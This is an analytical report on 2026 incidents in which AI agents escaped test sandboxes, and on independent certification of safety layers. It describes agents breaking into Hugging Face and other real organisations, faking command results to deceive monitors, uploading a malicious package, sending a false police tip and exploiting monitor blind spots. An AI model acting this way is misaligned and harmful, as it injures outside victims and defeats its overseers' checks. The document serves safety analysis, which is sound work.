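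OpenAI also limited the period to 26 June–13 July, which excluded the sighting in late May and the alert on 19 July. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The decisions on 27 June and 5 July fell within the period, but the seven questions did not cover how staff made them. So the human layer, which had the most opportunities to prevent the attack, received almost no independent examination.

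OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, state that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They could not run the internal model that carried out most of the attack, and they had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long. To analyse the transcripts, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent under review, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The investigation thus had the same weakness as a monitor that judges its own model family.

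Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to obtain the benchmark's solutions, according to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). In their most important correction, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the required flags and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, but OpenAI's version never made this check.

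The motive led the agents to tamper with the evidence. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained faked command results, all of them small tests as far as the reviewers could tell. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its monitors see. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read a different record from the one the reviewers received. The agents showed little sign of trying to fake their written reasoning, so a monitor would still have had useful evidence in July. A model that expected someone to read its reasoning might behave differently.

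According to The Decoder, METR had already said that a fuller investigation would require, among other things, the ability to run classifiers over training data to find out how often similar incidents had happened during training. The August review did not cover that question. It is good evidence about how the agents behaved, but it also shows how much a company can leave unexamined when it helps choose the questions.

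### Two network controls and a 30-minute rule

OpenAI concluded in its technical report that every security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack, and that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. This is close to the principle behind defence in depth and a clear change from an evaluation in which nearly everything depended on the sandbox.

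OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment on 20 July. High-risk code must now run inside virtual machines, behind two separate network controls, one at the sandbox and another in the wider computer cluster. An agent that gets past the first should still face the second. OpenAI has also added technical controls to stop a compromised job or service from changing its own network limits.

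Two controls give much less protection if both allow traffic to the same service. OpenAI still lets some high-risk jobs use a service that supplies stored copies of internet content. If both network controls let this traffic through, a flaw in that service could provide a way around both, much as the package service provided a way around the outbound block in July. OpenAI is hardening or replacing such services for this reason. The September incident suggests that the problem is hard to eliminate, since the agent in that case got out through DNS, another service that most networks need.

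The changes to monitoring are easier to assess. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation, a rule that would have covered ExploitGym. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, responders must then rule out a real breach or pause the activity within the 30-minute limit described earlier.

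This rule would have helped on 19 July if the 12:03 UTC alert had reached staff as a top-priority page. They would have had to pause the runs by 12:33, about two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. The rule might have made even more difference on 27 June, when staff knew the activity was real but saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a real breach of a critical boundary is itself a reason to pause. But the rule would have applied only if someone had classed the alert as that serious, which is far from certain for a network scan during a hacking test.

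Delays also remain possible, as the slow response in September showed. OpenAI is building tools that end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page, and it is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These changes seem at least as important as the new network controls, because the problem in May, June and early July was mostly that people didn't act on what they had already seen.

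OpenAI's wider plans could make the layers less independent. On 18 August it wrote that it expects AI models to soon do most security work, including defence against other models. If similar models watch the agents, test the sandbox and review the alerts, they may share the blind spots described in the previous section.

### Was it simply a bad sandbox?

A simpler explanation of the incident is that OpenAI built a poor sandbox. It gave many jobs the same credential and connected agents with advanced hacking skills to a service with internet access. Separating users and limiting what each can reach are long-established security practices. If the service had had no internet access, the same agents could not have carried out this attack, even with every other layer switched off.

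This explanation is right about how the agents got out, and it helps correct OpenAI's description of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events OpenAI lists are impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. All three had already occurred together in training in May, and OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent.

A flawed sandbox does not explain why the flaw remained for more than six weeks after a team saw agents using it. Companies also cannot count on building a sandbox without flaws. The agents also broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which another company had built and was defending. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that alignment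 had failed as much as security, although the company has some interest in an explanation that makes its sandboxing look less careless.

The strongest evidence against the simple explanation is that, after the service was rebuilt, agents were back on the internet for three days before they obtained data from Hugging Face's servers. If monitors had been reading the runs and staff had been expected to pause them, even a response that took a day could have prevented the break-in.

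## Responsibility divided among teams and companies

The attack on Hugging Face began inside one company, whose staff saw warning signs for weeks without stopping the work. Responsibility for acting is harder to assign when one company builds the model, a second builds the test and a third owns the server that the model breaks into. Writing down every layer's assumptions does not settle who has to check them, or who is responsible for the harm if nobody does.

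### Many hands and bystanders

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official separately, by asking whether the person's acts or omissions contributed to the outcome and whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known little, and blaming everyone equally, because that treats those who objected like those who caused the harm.

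Diffusion of responsibility is a psychological effect in which people do less because they know that others could act. It makes harm more likely, whereas the problem of many hands arises after the harm, when people try to work out who should answer for it.

John Darley and Bibb Latané measured the effect in 1968. Students talking over an intercom heard another student apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported it before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% among those who believed one other person was listening and to 31% among those who believed four others were. If bystanders decided independently, adding more of them would barely change the chance that nobody reports the seizure, which would be 15% with one bystander, 14% (0.38²) with two, and 16% (0.69⁵) with five.

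The experiment was small, and the other listeners were recordings. Real crowds often do better. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. Help was more likely when more people were present.

Technical reliance between layers is a different problem from divided responsibility. One engineer who runs both a sandbox and a monitor can make each depend on the other. Two teams can run layers that share no assumptions, yet each leave an alert for the other to answer. Making one person responsible for the alert would solve the second problem but not the first.

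### How extra safeguards can reduce safety

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding safeguards can make a system less safe. He was writing about proposals for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, and described three ways such efforts can backfire.

An extra safeguard can cause a failure that defeats the others. In Sagan's example, an extra aircraft engine can keep a plane flying if the rest stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Extra guards pose a similar danger because any of them might be working with the thieves. If each guard has a one in 1,000 chance of being willing to help a theft, the chance that at least one would help is about 1% with ten guards and nearly 10% with 100.

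Unlike spare pumps, people may also take less care because they know they have a backup. Sagan calls this social shirking. Finally, people who feel better protected may take greater risks. For example, the space shuttle Challenger's rocket joints had two rubber seals, and the officials who approved its launch in January 1986 expected the second to hold if the first failed, but the cold weather disabled both.

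Sagan had already described a case in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) in which a backup could have caused the mistake it was meant to prevent. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American base at Thule, Greenland. Part of its job was to watch the base's early-warning radar so that commanders could check whether the base had been attacked if they lost contact with it. If a bomb had exploded by accident near the radar, commanders might have thought the base was under attack.

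This evidence consists of cases chosen because something went wrong, so it can't show how often extra safeguards do more harm than good. Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication and overlap make public organisations more reliable, and commercial aviation, which uses a great deal of both, has a very good safety record. The claim about risk-taking is particularly uncertain. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied American seat-belt laws and found that belts saved lives, with no significant sign that drivers became more reckless. Sagan himself does not claim that redundancy always backfires.

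Shirking also has to be severe before adding a second checker lets more errors through. If one person working alone misses 5% of errors, two people working independently will together miss more than 5% only if each misses more than about 22% (√0.05). The threshold is lower if they tend to miss the same errors.

### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it to a child. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. The nurses nearly always complied, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the check was what the researchers call "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence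 the second, such as the dose she had just calculated.

When the rules required a double check, doses that received one were not significantly less likely to involve an error than doses that did not. The estimated odds of an error were 11% lower, but the data were consistent with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. When double-checking was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds were 29% lower. People may check more carefully when it is their own idea, but the nurses who chose to check may also have been more careful anyway.

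The study did not measure effort, so it can't show that nurses relaxed because a colleague was checking. In a randomised trial by Amy Douglass and colleagues (2018), which simulated an emergency, 33% of pairs noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of nurses working alone. All the pairs noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% of the single nurses. Together, the two studies suggest that a second check is worth having if it is done independently. At an AI company, a person who sees the monitor's verdict before reading a transcript is making a primed check.

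### The tests at Irregular

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a sandbox, Anthropic searched its own tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

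All six runs took place in test environments belonging to Irregular, which tests models for several developers. Each model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told each model in the prompt that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but the internet connection was open. Anthropic had also switched off the classifiers and monitoring it uses in its products, for the same reason that OpenAI ran ExploitGym without classifiers.

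Four of the runs attacked the same company. Irregular had accidentally given a fictional target a name that matched a real web domain. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online and extracted credentials that gave it access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

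Anthropic revised this account on 9 September. In August, collecting material for an independent investigation by METR had led staff to transcripts that the company's first search missed, before METR had reached any findings. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

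Models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). OpenAI's account, which Willison (2026) quotes, likewise describes an open connection and a fictional target whose name matched a real domain.

These cases fit the first part of Sagan's argument well. Testing a model before release is a safeguard, and here it gave the models a route to real victims. Because there are few qualified evaluators to choose from, one evaluator's mistake can affect several developers. But releasing the models untested could easily have been worse.

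### Who was supposed to check

The companies' accounts make some responsibilities clear and leave the most important one uncertain.

| Task | What happened | Who had the task |
|---|---|---|
| Building the environment | Internet access was left open | Irregular |
| Verifying that it was sealed | Nobody found the open connection | Unclear |
| Checking target names | One matched a real domain | Irregular |
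| Stating the model's limits | The prompt did not say which systems it could attack | Anthropic, for its own prompts |
| Reviewing transcripts and logs | Neither company noticed in time | Both could have done more |

Anthropic's July account attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular in one passage and to a "misconfiguration" that neither company knew about in another. A misunderstanding suggests that the companies had different ideas about whether the test should have internet access. This is plausible because Irregular considers controlled access essential for some realistic tests, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. A misconfiguration suggests that they agreed and somebody made a technical mistake. A written agreement would help with a misunderstanding, but a technical check before each run,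 such as trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment, would probably have exposed either problem.

Anthropic does not say in that account which company should have made this check. It says that careful validation of every internet path would have helped, and that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. It had watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Irregular planned to document its test setups better and improve its log monitoring.

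This is good evidence of the problem of many hands, but weaker evidence of diffusion of responsibility. Anthropic says its security work had missed evaluations, "above all" those run by third parties. Staff may have paid less attention to these tests because Irregular was running them, or they may have overlooked them. Evidence that Anthropic checked its own tests more carefully than similar ones at Irregular would help distinguish the two explanations.

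Sagan's third effect, taking greater risks because a barrier is in place, is also hard to establish here. Running dangerous tests without the usual safeguards resembles it, but the measurement could not be made with those safeguards on.

Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and someone should verify this before every evaluation. The organisations should have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that each task can be solved, and use a live monitor that ends any run that goes out of bounds. Prompts should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", so that the instruction still makes sense if the connection is open by mistake.

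These rules are much clearer than what came before, but Anthropic still needs a way to know whether a partner has followed them. The company has promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off internet access completely until it has a new process for containing models.

Teams that know who controls a model's internet connection still need a layer that stops the model from misusing it. In a separate evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

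### How far the models were at fault

In July, Anthropic described the Irregular incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It withdrew that judgement in September, after finding that its models had reasoned in biased ways and acted recklessly. The change affects how responsibility is divided, because Anthropic shared the test arrangements with Irregular but trained the models itself.

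Anthropic tested the point by replaying parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with altered evidence. Making the internet look more real made the model more likely to say that it might be real, but did not significantly change the model's actions. When a message stated unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued its original upload, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

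A reminder of which systems were in scope also worked best when it was recent. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A scope statement at the start might have prevented the attack from beginning, though the replays did not test this. Anthropic could not safely have relied on that statement throughout the original run of 1,881 actions.

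Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but its new offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Based on that reasoning, they would have wrongly classified the attack as a simulation, as the model had, regardless of who was responsible for running the model and the monitors.

### Outsiders as the last layer

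When every layer at the developer and its partner fails, the only protection left is whatever the victim happens to have. In July, that was a spam filter on a police website.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as an example of misbehaviour. Anderson, in *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, reports that Anthropic and the police confirmed one such case. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder, and the model sent a false tip through the site's form.

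The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description", according to Anthropic's statement in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic reveals AI model submitted false homicide tip to police*. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page had not described a suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

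The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. This was fortunate, but it is little evidence that the filter would stop the next one. Haiku had left the optional name and contact fields blank, and a tip with a plausible name and phone number might have got through. Strictly speaking, nobody at Anthropic was relying on the filter, because nobody there knew it was needed.

Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Before Anthropic told them, the police could not have warned detectives to watch for similar tips or checked whether others had got past the filter.

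It was not clear who, if anyone, was legally to blame. Knowingly giving a false report to police is a misdemeanour in Pennsylvania, but The Times of Israel notes that the statute refers to "a person". Claude is not a person, and Anthropic's employees apparently did not know about the tip when the model sent it. This resembles Thompson's problem but is harder because the immediate cause was a model.

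The victims in Irregular's tests were not a reliable last layer of defence either. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. PyPI removed the malicious package within about an hour, but Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran it belonged to security vendors looking for malware, and one vendor's scanner leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter a live database. The scanner was meant to detect attacks but gave the attacker a way in, as one would expect from Sagan's argument.

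### A duty that nobody can pass on

Australian road transport law deals with divided responsibility by giving each business its own duty. The Heavy Vehicle National Law covers vehicles over 4.5 tonnes everywhere except Western Australia and the Northern Territory. It defines a "chain of responsibility" that includes the driver's employer, the vehicle's operator, the scheduler, the businesses that send and receive the goods, and those that pack, load and unload them. Since October 2018, each has had to ensure the safety of its own transport activities, so far as is reasonably practicable.

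Suppose a warehouse keeps a truck waiting for five hours and then insists on the original delivery time. The driver may have to speed or skip a rest break. The warehouse may have breached its duty even though it does not employ the driver, and the trucking company may have breached its own by failing to plan for delays. A regulator can act even without a crash. Executives must also exercise due diligence to ensure that their company meets its duty.

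Under the law, nobody may transfer a duty to someone else. Several parties can have the same duty at once, and each must carry it out as far as it can influence the risk. A business can hire a contractor to do the work, but it keeps its own duty even if the contract makes safety the contractor's responsibility. This is close to Thompson's approach, because each party's responsibility depends on what it did and could have done, rather than on finding one culprit.

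A similar rule for AI testing would have made it much harder for the open connection to go without anyone responsible for it. Irregular would have had a duty to seal the environment it built, and Anthropic to ensure that its models ran only in a sealed one, since it could have refused to supply them otherwise. Neither could have defended itself by saying it thought the other had checked. The rule would also discourage developers from setting release dates that leave evaluators too little time to verify the environment.

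Giving two companies the same duty would not by itself prevent diffusion of responsibility, and might even encourage it. The nurses in Westbrook's study shared a duty to check, and nearly all complied, but very few checked independently. The companies would do better to divide the work into separate tests. Irregular could inspect the configuration, and Anthropic could test the connection from inside the environment without first seeing Irregular's result.

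It also would not remove technical reliance or common causes. Both companies could do everything reasonably practicable and still use monitors that fail to detect the same false story. "Reasonably practicable" is easier to apply to trucking, which has legal limits on weight and working hours, than to AI testing, which has few equivalents. Anthropic's August practices could serve as a starting point, though a developer should not be the only one to decide what counts as adequate care in its own tests.

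Enforcement would also be harder. An inspector can stop a truck and weigh it, but evaluations run on private servers, and in July neither of the victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Regulators would therefore often depend on companies to report their own failures. Large penalties might discourage a company from searching 481 million transcripts for more failures, so the law would need to treat prompt disclosure much more leniently than concealment.

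The Philadelphia police would have no new duty under such a rule, which seems right, because they had no part in the test or control over it. They would still need to hear about the tip quickly. A general duty of care leaves room to argue about how quickly, so a law for AI testing should set a deadline for telling outsiders that a model has affected them.

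## The case for certifying each layer independently

A duty to check another company's layer is hard to carry out if nobody has written down what the layer is supposed to do. An independent certificate would fill that gap. The argument for requiring one for every layer has four premises:

1. The people who run each layer rely on claims about other layers that they do not check.
2. Builders tend to overrate their own layer.
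3. An independent party can find faults that the builder misses.
4. A certificate that states a layer's assumptions exposes circular reliance.

The conclusion is that someone independent should certify each layer separately. The premises don't strictly establish the need for separate certification, since an outsider could examine all the layers together and record every assumption. But developers also keep changing which layers they use together. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with its classifiers off and no monitor, and a finding about the full set of layers would not have shown how effective the sandbox was on its own.

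### What builders and outsiders find

The incidents of 2026 support the first premise. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access when they did, and OpenAI left its classifiers off because it trusted a sandbox that agents had already escaped. Both companies have since added checks, so this habit can change.

The evidence that builders overrate their own layers is more mixed. OpenAI believed it had validated the sandbox that failed in July. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured, and that OpenAI paused access. But companies disclose such cases because something went wrong, so they are not a fair sample of builders' judgement. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own tests showed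 that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

Better evidence comes from researchers who attack other people's defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompts that bypass a model's safety training or insert hidden instructions. Most of the builders had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. These were mainly research prototypes, so the figure may not apply to classifiers that companies have deployed. The results do suggest that builders go wrong more often by choosing attacks their layer can already stop than by misreporting their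 tests.

The same study supports the third premise, but outsiders do well only if they have time and use different methods. The outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack corrected a mistaken account of the agents' motive, but they had only six days on site and relied on AI agents to read the transcripts. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one reviewer, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the output of the agents they used was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident". Sometimes the prospect of outside review is enough to uncover a problem, as when Anthropic's staff found their fourth incident while gathering material for METR.

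### Earning credit in a chemical plant

Chemical engineers already have a rule for deciding which safeguards other people may count on. In layer of protection analysis, which the Center for Chemical Process Safety set out in a 2001 guidebook, engineers take one accident scenario at a time. They estimate how often its first cause occurs and multiply this by the chance that each safeguard fails when needed. A safeguard enters the multiplication only if it is:

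- effective, meaning that it can prevent the harm by itself if it works;
- independent of the first cause and of every other safeguard already counted;
- auditable, meaning that someone can confirm its performance from records and tests.

Suppose the control system that stops a petrol tank from overfilling fails once in ten years. The tank also has an alarm, which the operator misses one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off, which fails one time in 100. Multiplying the three failure rates gives an estimate of one overflow in 10,000 years. But the alarm uses the same gauge as the control system, so a stuck gauge disables both. The alarm therefore doesn't count as a separate safeguard in that scenario, and the estimate becomes one overflow in 1,000 years. The company then has to add another safeguard or justify the higher risk.

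A tank overflowed in much this way at the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005, and the explosion injured 43 people. The gauge stuck, so the alarms that depended on it stayed silent. The tank also had an independent high-level switch, but it could not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the operating position. Official investigators found that the people who installed and ran the switch did not understand what the padlock was for. The switch would have passed the test of independence, and only a proper audit would have caught its reliance on the padlock.

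Under these rules, an AI developer has fewer safety layers than it appears to. Chemical engineers count a sensor, its alarm and the operator who responds as one safeguard because each is useless without the others, so a monitor and the people it pages would also count as one. A monitor that is not switched on would get no credit, and a classifier adapted from the model it guards would probably get only part of the credit its test score suggests.

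### Who assesses, and when a requirement can be split

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, requires a more independent assessor when the danger is greater. It grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For functions that act only when needed, the scheme is roughly as follows.

| Level | Highest permitted chance of failure when needed | Minimum independence of the assessor |
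|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | Another person |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | Another person or another department |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | Another department or another organisation |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Another organisation |

Where the table offers a choice, the standard favours the more independent assessor if the design is new or complex, or if the builders have little experience with similar designs. All of these conditions apply to AI safety layers, so a developer that followed the standard would have most of them assessed by an outside organisation, or at least by one inside the company with separate management and resources.

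*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) suggests that the capability and security levels AI developers set for themselves may be a counterpart to these engineering levels. But industry standards normally support the engineering levels, while the AI levels rest on voluntary commitments. The paper also acknowledges that engineers have long had reservations about the engineering levels.

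ISO 26262, the car industry's version of the standard, covers how to split a safety requirement across layers. It grades requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. An engineer may split a grade D requirement, such as "never brake hard without a command", between two elements built to the less strict grade B, provided that each can meet the requirement by itself. But the engineer must first analyse dependent failures. These include cascading failures, in which a fault in one element makes the other fail, and common-cause failures. If the two elements are not independent enough, both must meet grade D. Two copies of the same software do not normally qualify for the lower grade.

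AI developers tend to relax one safeguard because another exists before analysing how the two might fail together. In the invented example, the monitoring team cut its reading to one transcript in fifty because there was a sandbox, and nobody analysed how monitoring and the sandbox might fail together. The car standard would have required the team to read every transcript until someone completed that analysis.

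The standard also allows a supplier to build a part before knowing which car it will go into. The supplier writes down what it has assumed about the car, and the car maker must confirm each assumption for its own model. If an assumption does not hold, the part or the car must change. This arrangement is very close to a certificate for a safety layer.

These precedents show that companies can work this way at scale, but how many accidents the rules have prevented is unknown, because nobody has run a comparable industry without them. Their reliability figures also come from long records of valve and switch failures, and AI developers do not have such records.

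### A specimen certificate

Suppose the company with the two teams wants a certificate for its monitor. The certifier first checks what the monitor covers, because a monitor that misses only 2% of the dangerous transcripts it reads still misses about 98% of all dangerous runs if it reads one transcript in fifty. So the company agrees to have the monitor read every transcript, and the certifier issues the following certificate. All the details are invented.

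| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Layer | Transcript monitor, version 3, with the on-call staff it alerts |
| Guarantee | Reads every transcript. For each kind of attempt tested, alerts a person within 15 minutes at least 92% of the time |
| Assumption 1 | Agents cannot alter logs before the monitor reads them (the sandbox team must ensure this) |
| Assumption 2 | Agents write out their plans as openly as they did in the test (alignment team) |
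| Assumption 3 | Staff receive no more than 40 alerts a day (research managers) |
| Measured miss rate | 12 of 600 staged attempts: 1 of 200 network escapes, 2 of 200 uses of stolen credentials, 9 of 200 attempts spread over many small steps |
| Test conditions | One agent model, normal staffing, attackers who had not studied the monitor; 3 false alarms per 1,000 harmless runs |
| Shared components | Same model family as the agents; same administrator sign-in as the sandbox and the stop switch |
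| Expiry | 90 days, or at once if anyone changes the monitor, the agent model or the logging |
| Who must be told | If an assumption fails: the on-call security lead immediately, and within the hour every team whose own certificate relies on this one |

The guarantee is weaker than the 2% average because it has to hold for the worst category, where nine misses in 200 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of nearly 8%. An attacker would choose that category, so other teams should plan for its miss rate to be that high.

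Assumption 3 would otherwise be easy to overlook. At three false alarms per 1,000 runs, staff would receive 40 alerts a day at about 13,000 daily runs. A research manager who starts a larger evaluation would invalidate the monitor's certificate without changing the monitor. OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation involved tens of thousands of agents, so the assumption could realistically fail this way.

Certificates also make it possible to find circular reliance between layers. The monitor relies on the sandbox to protect its logs. If the sandbox's certificate includes the assumption "monitoring catches any agent that uses the package service", the two layers rely on each other, and an agent could leave through the package service, edit the logs and remain unseen. A simple program could find such loops among hundreds of certificates, but it cannot find an assumption that nobody has written down.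 The fourth premise is therefore true only to the extent that certifiers are good at asking what would make a test result misleading.

OpenAI's monitoring already produces some of the evidence a certifier would want. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, an AI reviewer checks a random 5% of the activity that passes the first detectors. If the reviewer found three dangerous cases in that sample, about 60 had probably got past the detectors in total. The estimate leaves out anything the reviewer cannot recognise. It also doesn't cover frontier training runs or internal Codex use, which skip the detectors and go straight to the reviewer.

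OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident would provide much less of the information the certificate needs. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the expanded system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. But the certifier would have to record that the test covered only one past incident, chosen by the system's builder.

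Alignment training is harder to certify. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines what a certificate would have to establish for a model trained by having AI systems argue with each other. A developer would have to defend four claims: that training has come close to a stable outcome of the debate game, that in such an outcome the model errs in at most a small share of cases, that this share will not rise during use, and that errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable result. The argument also assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough. The fourth claim depends heavily on what the model can reach and how quickly people can stop it, so much of the support for it would have to come from other layers.

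### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX based on a safety assessment that depended on pilots responding quickly to a fault. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used only one of the plane's two sensors on any given flight. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the pilots would start to correct it within about three seconds, so it classed a mistaken activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could cause the activation. Boeing's assumption about the pilots, who were the safety layer behind MCAS, had therefore justified letting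 the software rely on a single sensor.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing had tested the pilots' response by moving the tail surface in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor fault that would cause the movement. In the real flights, the faulty sensor also shook the control column and set off speed and altitude warnings, and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. A committee of the US House of Representatives (2020) reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and found the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this.

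Part of the explanation is that the certifier was not very independent. Since 2009 the FAA had authorised a unit of Boeing employees to approve much of Boeing's work on the agency's behalf. In 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on the system was adequate. Boeing had also made MCAS about four times as powerful during development, and key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. The expiry and notification entries in the specimen certificate would have helped keep those engineers informed.

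A more independent certifier might still have missed the problem with the assumption about pilots. The Safety Board found that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, so an outsider applying the same guidance could have accepted them. This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, because writing an assumption down exposes circular reliance without showing that the assumption is false. The certifier must also ask who guarantees the assumption and test it under the conditions in which it would be relied on. For MCAS, that meant putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator with a failed sensor and all the warnings going off. For a monitor, it means paging the real on-call staff during a busy evaluation, when they expect to see hacking and may dismiss the alert.

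### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Nancy Leveson of MIT, who ran the experiment with 27 programs described earlier, objects more generally in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety belongs to a whole system and that accidents can happen even when every part does what its designers specified. For example, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most probably because its legs sent a brief false signal as they unfolded. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew the legs could do this, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, so separate certificates for the legs and the software could both have been correct.

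The usual reply is that a safety case must join the separate certificates into one argument. Its writers start from the harm, work out the ways it could happen, and show which layers would stop each one. They then check that each layer's assumptions match another's guarantee, look for circular reliance and shared components, and test the layers together. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes such an exercise on a real AI deployment. The team defended a few dozen small claims about the model and its monitoring, then wrote a couple of pages on each of nine possible routes to harm, explaining how the claims combined to make that route unlikely.

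This partly answers Leveson. Abadi and Lamport proved that safe parts make a safe whole if the specifications cover every way the parts affect one another. In her examples, the specifications left some of these out, and a safety case assembled only from certificates would have the same gaps. Her criticism therefore holds when the parts are certified first. Whoever combines the certificates has to analyse the whole system before anyone certifies the parts, so that the software's certificate has to address the possibility that "the legs may send a false signal".

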